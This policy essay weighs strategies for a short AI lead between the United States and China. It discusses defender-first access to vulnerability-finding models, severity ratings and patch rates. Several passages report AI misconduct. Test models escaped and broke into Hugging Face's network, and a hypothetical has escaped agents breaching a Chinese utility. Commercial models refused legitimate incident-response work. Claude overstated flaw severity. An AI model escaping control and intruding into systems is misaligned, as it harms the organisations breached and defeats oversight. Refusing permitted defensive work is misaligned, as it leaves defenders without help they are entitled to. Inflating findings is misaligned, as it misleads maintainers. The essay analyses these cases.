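Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, is to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than to stop the leader from getting ahead. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, and want American leaders to have as many options as possible once advanced AI exists.

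Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with promises. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would protect its infrastructure, prepare to keep operating during disruptions, and preserve enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

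This could shorten a window at both ends. Defenders would adapt sooner, and backup systems would make the leader's preparations longer and less certain. If five command networks share no weakness, an attack with an 80% chance of disabling each one has only a 33% chance of disabling them all.

Mazarr is confident partly because uneven progress will not give either side a comprehensive advantage. That is a good argument against sudden world domination, but a country could still cross a single threshold while average at everything else. Resilience helps here because a defender can build backups without knowing which field its rival will lead in.

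Its main drawback is that it is slow. Exercises and emergency plans can begin within weeks, but replacing old control systems or moving data centres takes years. If the United States had a six-month warning that China was about to gain an edge, most of the protection would have to be in place already.

### Which strategy suits a lead of months?

The table gives rough judgements, since no government has tried any of these strategies against a real lead in AI.

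| Strategy | Time needed | What a government must know about its rival | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage | Weeks to months, if access already exists | How far its secret research has progressed | A false alarm could start a war |
| Pledges and deposits | Months, once both sides agree | Whether it would accept the penalty and break its word | The follower attacks anyway, or trusts a leader that breaks its promise |
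| AI and weapons that cannot attack | Years | That it has no hidden systems without the limits | The follower relies on limits that the leader has evaded |
| Resilience | Weeks for emergency plans, years for new equipment | Very little | An attack does more damage than expected |

Verification is also harder to agree on because it can expose secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have reassured each side but also given its rival a chance to spy, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects the same trouble with AI, where anything that proves compliance may also reveal secrets. Daley also thinks the two sides would agree to warn each other only if neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that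 expected a monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

The strategies also conflict. MAIM depends on data centres that rivals can damage, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, but Frelinger and Mueller want to make the same industry more resilient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that followed Mazarr and formally promised not to attack its rival's AI programme could not also threaten to sabotage it.

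Protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems avoids most of this conflict, because it makes an attack less useful without shielding anyone's bid for superintelligence. It also doesn't require a government to work out whether a window has opened. When a lead lasts months, protection is therefore a better place to start than sabotage or a promise that depends on inspections. Giving defenders powerful models before attackers can use them can speed this up.

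## Can defenders be given the advantage first?

An AI company can give defenders a head start by withholding a new model from the public and offering it first to the people who maintain important software. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026. Early access has worked well for finding flaws, but maintainers have so far repaired only a small share of them. Systems that take a year to update would stay exposed long after attackers caught up.

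### What has to go right

Defender-first access depends on a chain of steps, and each of them can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The company restricts the model | Outsiders get access anyway, or a rival releases a similar model |
| The company chooses which defenders to admit | It overlooks important organisations, or they can't meet its conditions |
| Defenders search for flaws | They miss some and waste time on false alarms |
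| Maintainers write and test repairs | They receive more reports than they can handle |
| Owners install the repairs | Their equipment is too old, or they have no staff to do it |
| The company releases the model with safeguards | Attackers get around the safeguards, or the safeguards block defenders |

The time between releasing a patch and installing it is especially dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and work out how to attack machines still running the old one. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* quotes researchers who tested Mythos Preview on recent patches as saying that one person could now turn a month's worth of patches into working attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the tests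 covered flaws in Firefox and Windows.

Researchers conventionally wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, before describing it publicly. This gives owners some time to update, but attackers can find the flaw without the description by comparing the patched and unpatched versions.

### A six-month head start

Suppose attackers get comparable AI six months after the first defenders do, and the defenders need four months to find and repair a flaw. That leaves two months to install the repair. If installation takes longer than that,

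months exposed = time to find and repair + time to install − head start

A system that takes a year to update is not safe until month 16, so it stays exposed for ten months after attackers catch up. Without the defenders' head start, it would stay exposed for 16 months.

This assumes that attackers can't use the flaw until they have AI as good as the defenders'. If they can use older AI to work out the flaw from the repair, the exposure begins when the repair is published in month 4.

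| Time to install | No head start | Six-month head start, attackers need comparable AI | Six-month head start, attackers work from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months exposed | Not exposed | 1 month exposed |
| 2 months | 6 months | Not exposed | 2 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 10 months | 12 months |

The head start helps in every row, but making it longer would not improve the last column, where exposure lasts as long as installation. Holding the repair back until month 6 wouldn't help either, since owners would need just as long to install it then. Faster installation helps in both cases. If the slowest system took 6 months to update rather than 12, its exposure would fall from 10 months to 4, or from 12 to 6 in the last column.

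Defenders who join late get a shorter head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Models that Anthropic considered similar had arrived by September, so an organisation that joined in June had about three months. That is less than the four months the example allows just for finding and repairing a flaw.

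### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the same day it announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

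The model quickly found flaws that people had missed for decades. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported 530 severe flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14%). A severe flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

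The newest figures come from a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity in open-source software, including some found by other Claude models.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

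Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. The dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainer publishes a fix, even if few people have installed it.

The 12% may also make the programme look slower than it is. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% of 26,153 findings, or roughly 2,600, had reached a maintainer about five months after the launch (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). About half of the reports in November's total were therefore probably no more than two months old, and many repairs may still be on the way. But the share repaired was no higher in November than in May, so maintainers were not catching up with the reports.

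Organisations have been much quicker to repair their own code. Customers using Claude Security, a tool that ran on one of Anthropic's public models, fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They didn't have to persuade an overworked volunteer to read a report. For the same reason, the open-source figures probably understate how much companies such as Microsoft and Apple have fixed, though Anthropic has not published a total for its partners' repairs.

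Garrity also found that Claude overstated the severity of the flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them. The dashboard at the time showed 421 repairs, but the detailed list behind it showed only 202. Garrity's company sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these numbers against Anthropic's published records.

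Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that nobody changed the record. But Anthropic could correct totals that don't match without helping attackers.

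### Wider access, with conditions

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

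A week later Anthropic released a public version of its next model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked risky requests about hacking and biology. Glasswing members could upgrade to a less restricted version, Mythos 5. This has become the usual arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through products that don't let users write their own instructions to the model. A customer might submit code and receive suggested repairs, but could not ask for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These measures look better suited to the shortage of repairs than another search for vulnerabilities,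 although a person still has to approve each repair.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of direct access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Level | Who can use it, and for what | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers who investigate attacks or confirm flaws | None by default | Two days |
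| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks | 25 | None; the US government helps to review each application |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Applicants must prove their identity and meet security requirements, which are stricter at the higher levels. By default, they may use the models only on their own organisation's systems, so a security company needs separate approval to use them on its customers' systems.

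### OpenAI's programme and the government's review

OpenAI has put more weight on checking users and less on withholding models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began with the general model available to the public and relaxed the safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI lists three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as the most permissive of the three. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw to check that a repair works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and tells the user how to apply for trusted access.

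In June, OpenAI also began letting vetted security companies build its trusted-access model into the products they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. Anthropic announced something similar two months later. The two companies now have similar systems, with a restricted public version, a less restricted version for vetted users, and products for customers who need only the results.

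The US government has added a voluntary review before release through an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can give officials a powerful model up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify.

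Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the framework covered only closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. During the review, a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model.

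The review could catch a dangerous model before it spreads, but it may use up part of the defenders' head start. If a rival will catch up in six months and officials keep the model to themselves for the first month, software maintainers have only five months with it. In the earlier example, that leaves one month for installation instead of two. Officials could avoid most of this loss by choosing the trusted partners early and ending the review early when they find nothing alarming.

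Other parts of the order deal more directly with repairs. They require agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These measures could matter more than the review because they might get patches installed sooner.

### Who gets left out

AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access might find flaws that its competitors can't, and the AI companies profit from selling it.

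While access is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it first, and starting with widely used software is sensible. Anthropic estimates that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If one of them repairs its code, its customers benefit without using the model themselves. But a water company gets little from this if its software was custom-written or its controllers no longer receive updates. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access in June.

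Access has since become easier for small operators. Defense Access is available on ordinary paid plans, and the price of using Mythos fell by about two-thirds between the Preview and version 5.2. But neither change gives a rural hospital the staff to install patches or the money to replace old scanners.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller AI developers worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The framework excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review could hardly have stopped those.

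### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

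The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations. The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

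While the suspension was still in force, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, criticised it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. Ferren argued that the United States was wasting a brief chance to repair its networks before China had a model like Mythos, and that defenders should get these tools as widely as possible, even if some malicious users get them too. Ferren also wanted the government to help pay for access, since AI companies that go public may become less willing to subsidise it.

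Ferren also warned that allies would not rely on American models if Washington could switch them off without notice. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly made the same point to other G7 leaders. The August framework did little to reassure allies, because it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

The usual objection to wide release is that it would arm attackers sooner. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. If someone released such a model without those safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. But access restrictions can also fail. Ferren wrote that the government reportedly changed course partly because outsiders had got into restricted models.

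By the head-start formula, this disagreement depends on whether wider access shortens the time to find and repair flaws by more than it shortens the head start. Releasing the model to everyone on the first day removes the head start, so the system that takes a year to update stays exposed for 16 months instead of ten. Ferren's less extreme proposal gives many more defenders access, with some risk of leaks. Suppose this cuts the time to find and repair flaws from four months to two, but a leak shortens the head start from six months to five. Exposure then falls from ten months to nine. If the leak leaves a head start of only two months, exposure rises to 12.

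Glasswing's results suggest that admitting more people just to search for flaws would save little time, because tens of thousands of findings are already waiting for review. Admitting more organisations that will repair their own code could save a lot of time. Ferren's case therefore strongly supports giving access to software companies and infrastructure operators, but only weakly supports unrestricted release.

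The suspension probably did limited damage. Users of Fable 5 lost about 19 days, roughly a tenth of a six-month head start, and Glasswing partners could presumably keep working with the older Mythos Preview, which wasn't suspended. The damage to trust that Ferren warned about may matter for longer. An ally that expects another sudden cut-off has good reason to keep a different model ready, even a worse one.

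### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face found that safeguards could hinder defenders when it investigated the July intrusion into its network by OpenAI's escaped test models. Its investigators wanted AI to help them work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log contained real attack commands and that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

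The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords left their network. An American company had used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) treats this as evidence of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other.

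GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in hacking, but it was more useful for this job than a stronger model that refused to do it. Hugging Face advised defenders to test a capable model in advance and have it ready to run on their own hardware. It did not conclude that companies should remove their safeguards.

That is good advice for a company with AI engineers and powerful chips, but it is not much use to a small hospital. A hospital could apply for Defense Access, which now covers this kind of investigation, but it would have to apply before an attack. The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so even a two-day approval would have come too late to help stop it.

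### Whose systems become safer?

Giving American defenders access first makes it harder for China to use a similar model against the United States once it catches up, but it doesn't remove the United States' window of advantage over China in the meantime. Like migrating first to new encryption, it could even make the United States more tempted to use that advantage.

Shared software reduces this problem. Chinese organisations can install a repair to Linux or Firefox as soon as it comes out, no matter who found the flaw. The leader can't keep such a flaw open in its rival's systems without also leaving its own exposed, unless it secretly repairs its own copies. The NSA faces this choice between repairing flaws and keeping them open, since it helps run the new clearinghouse for repairs and also searches for weaknesses in foreign networks.

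The repairs don't protect software that only China uses, such as the control system of a Chinese power company. The company's engineers would need a Chinese model as good as Mythos, or help from the United States, to find the flaws in that system.

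## Could rivals share defenses without sharing weapons?

Rivals can safely share some defenses, such as published software patches and new encryption standards, because these don't give away a weapon. An AI model that finds flaws is much harder to share, because it can also be used to attack. Telling a rival about weak points in its own networks is also risky, because it reveals how they were found. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but they have not announced any plan to protect each other's systems.

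### Why help a rival defend itself?

A follower that feels safe has less reason to strike first. In the earlier example from Patell and Guest's model, the follower attacked because a 24% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 24, and it would lose only 20 by attacking. If better defenses cut the possible loss to 80, the expected loss falls to 19.2 and the follower waits. Defenses also keep working if the leader's intentions change, whereas a promise may not.

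Chinese officials already describe American models as a threat. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not accuse the United States of using either model against China. The fear is plausible, though a security ministry has reasons to emphasise foreign threats.

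The leader gives up intelligence and military options to provide this reassurance. A government that expects a war over Taiwan may want to keep a flaw that would let it blind Chinese radars. But the leader can keep most of its access even after many repairs. If an agency can enter each of many Chinese networks through three separate flaws, and repairs close half of all the flaws at random, it loses access to only about one network in eight, because all three flaws must be closed to keep it out. The other seven remain open, so China has little reason to feel safer until repairs are nearly complete.

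Losing access to a rival's AI research can also make the leader more nervous. In the earlier example of spies watching that research, an alarm had a 32% chance of being right. If worse access doubled the false alarms, that chance would fall to 19%. A leader should therefore be more willing to help protect a rival's hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems than the laboratories it needs to watch.

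In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that sharing technology with a rival may calm it but also tends to make it better at attacking. Mueller is more positive about resilience, because many ways of surviving an attack don't threaten anyone.

### Repairs, models and secrets

| What the leader shares | What the rival gains besides protection | How safe it is to share |
|---|---|---|
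| Encryption standards | Nothing secret | Safe |
| Repairs for widely used software | A way to attack anyone who has not installed them | Fairly safe, and already routine |
| Methods for testing models | Ways to bring out dangerous abilities as well as detect them | Depends on the method |
| Alerts about incidents | Some idea of what the leader can detect | Depends on the detail |
| A model that finds flaws | The ability to attack | Unsafe |
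| A list of weak points in the rival's own networks | Evidence of how the leader got in | Costly to the leader |

Published repairs help both sides, but they help the side that installs them faster more. If American companies install a repair within a month and Chinese power companies take a year, publication leaves the Chinese companies exposed 11 months longer. A leader that wanted to reassure its rival could also help with installation, for example by publishing instructions for old equipment.

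Sharing a flaw privately before the repair is ready carries more risk. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so the government would soon learn of a flaw disclosed to a Chinese company. Publishing the repair for everyone at once gives neither government a head start, though whoever found the flaw still has one.

China could test every repair it received, but it couldn't check how many flaws the United States had kept back. Standards raise a similar problem of trust. In 2013 the American standards agency advised against using one of its own random-number generators after reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Such tampering is easier to catch when designs are public, because cryptographers in any country can examine them. The weaknesses that American companies found in current encryption in 2026 give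 both countries a reason to examine the designs that will replace it.

To repair software used only in China, a Chinese power company could use the American products that return fixes without giving customers the model. But it would have to show its code to an American company, which Beijing would be unlikely to allow.

At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report summarised in telecomlive.in's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Anthropic refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House reacted with alarm. The request was reasonable from the follower's side, since Mythos could have helped to repair Chinese software, but to the leader it was a request for a weapon.

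Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the same worry to the restrictions that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. It was unclear who had used the model or how. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

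### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has helped rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. Around 1960 American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, although it is hard to tell how much the American example influenced that decision.

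After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid for safer rail cars to carry Russian warheads and for fences and alarms at storage sites. Russia accepted the help because it was short of money and both governments feared theft, but Russia still limited what American visitors could see.

Sharing the locks themselves proved harder. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided in the early 1990s not to give China the technology, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The same fear arose over Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Pakistan did accept nearly $100 million in other help, including training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites.

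States have accepted ideas and ordinary equipment more readily than foreign devices inside their warheads. The same would probably be true of AI. China can read a software patch and test it before installing it, but it would be very unlikely to run an American model inside its nuclear command system.

The comparison makes sharing look easier than it is. Locks on Soviet missiles took away almost no American military advantage, because no American plan depended on a Soviet officer firing one without permission. Repairing a software flaw, however, may close a route that American hackers use every day.

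### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. He later offered to share the shield with the Soviet Union, including at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev did not believe the offer, and replied that the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or machinery for dairies. He wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

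Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt the offer. The shield did not exist, a later president could have withdrawn the offer, and many American officials opposed giving the technology away. Parts of the shield, such as powerful lasers in space, might also have served as weapons.

Even an honest offer might not have made either side safe. Suppose each country has 5,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 500. One country fires 3,000, and the 2,500 that get through destroy all but 400 of the other's warheads. The other country fires those 400 back, and the attacker's shield stops them all. Without shields, hundreds of warheads could have hit the attacker, so equal defenses have made striking first more attractive. Software repairs don't have this effect, because they weaken the first attack rather than the retaliation.

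An American offer to share defensive AI would face the same objection Gorbachev raised. In the week of the November summit between Trump and Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China could fairly ask why the United States would share AI defenses while refusing to sell it those chips.

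### Does uncertainty favour cooperation?

Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning, and that this gives rivals a reason to cooperate on defense. States don't know which advances will come next, how well new weapons will work in war, or what their rivals have stolen. More intelligence or investment won't remove these doubts.

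An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a state gains 20 if it is ahead during a window and loses 100 if it is behind. Defenses that protect both sides reduce both numbers to zero. If p is the chance of being the one ahead, the state should prefer shared defenses when

(1 − p) × 100 > p × 20

A state should share only if it is less than about 83% sure of being ahead. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to be the victim than the attacker, and between nuclear powers that difference could be very large.

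Drexler therefore considers confidence in victory dangerous in itself, because once one side looks certain to win, the other may take extreme measures. His example is a nuclear explosion high above the sea, which could destroy the electronics in data centres for hundreds of kilometres around without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would respond in kind rather than strike its cities.

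The argument is weakest when one side thinks it is ahead, as the American government does now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, said in November that keeping the technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Kreps warns that uncertainty causes miscalculation, and a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead may want insurance but may also be more afraid of an attack.

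Timing is another difficulty because Drexler expects large defensive forces that rivals can verify to come last. He expects AI to make software provably secure first, then to allow inspections that reveal only what each side needs to know, and then to expand manufacturing, and the defensive forces depend on all three. The factories that could build those forces could also build offensive weapons, so a window might open before the defenses were ready. If a lead lasts months, secure software is the most promising part of the plan, provided that owners can install it in time.

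### Telling civilian AI from military AI

Ordinary arms control would probably not close the gap. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look nearly identical and are spread across the whole economy. An inspector who examined a country's AI closely enough to enforce a limit might learn about its algorithms, companies and military plans, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

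AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it could look like a cargo vessel. A drone that monitors crops could search for soldiers with little more than a software change.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can deliberately keep some of these differences visible. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. They made these choices for military and practical reasons, but as a result each side could tell a missile from a space rocket.

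One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and audit one another. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to obtain its military technology. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

This approach fits drones and missiles better than hacking. A rival learns little from a label on a military model when a civilian model can find the same software flaws. Members would also have to admit inspectors, and every audit could expose secrets, the same risk that made ordinary arms control unattractive.

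According to Vaynman and Volpe, the cartel can work only if any secret lead is short, cheating brings only a limited advantage, and the first state to develop AGI does not gain a massive ability to eliminate its rivals. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for a decisive window to open. If they are wrong, the cartel would fail when the danger was greatest. A limited lead in hacking might still satisfy their conditions, because it would not let either side disarm the other.

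### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Some American ideas for the talks came close to shared protection. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that American and Chinese laboratories share information to prevent them.

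Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first dialogue in September. The agreement that followed was narrower than those ideas. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements in which both governments promise a communication channel for AI incidents and further talks on risks and benefits. The quoted statements do not mention joint monitoring, shared repairs or help for either side's defenders.

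In November Bessent added that the countries expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit that month, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement might prevent an accidental attack by an AI system, but a president could still order a deliberate attack.

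If AI agents escaped from an American company, as they did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning through the incident channel might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. But a government could use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, so the warning would be more convincing if it included the details needed to stop the agents.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An earlier scheme shows why such details matter. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to share early warnings of missile launches, but it never began operating.

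If both sides improved their defenses, their spies would learn less, but even limited talks could replace some of the lost information. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That also gives Chinese officials a reason to be careful about what they reveal. A practical next step would be to exchange patches for software both countries use, since neither would have to describe its own networks.
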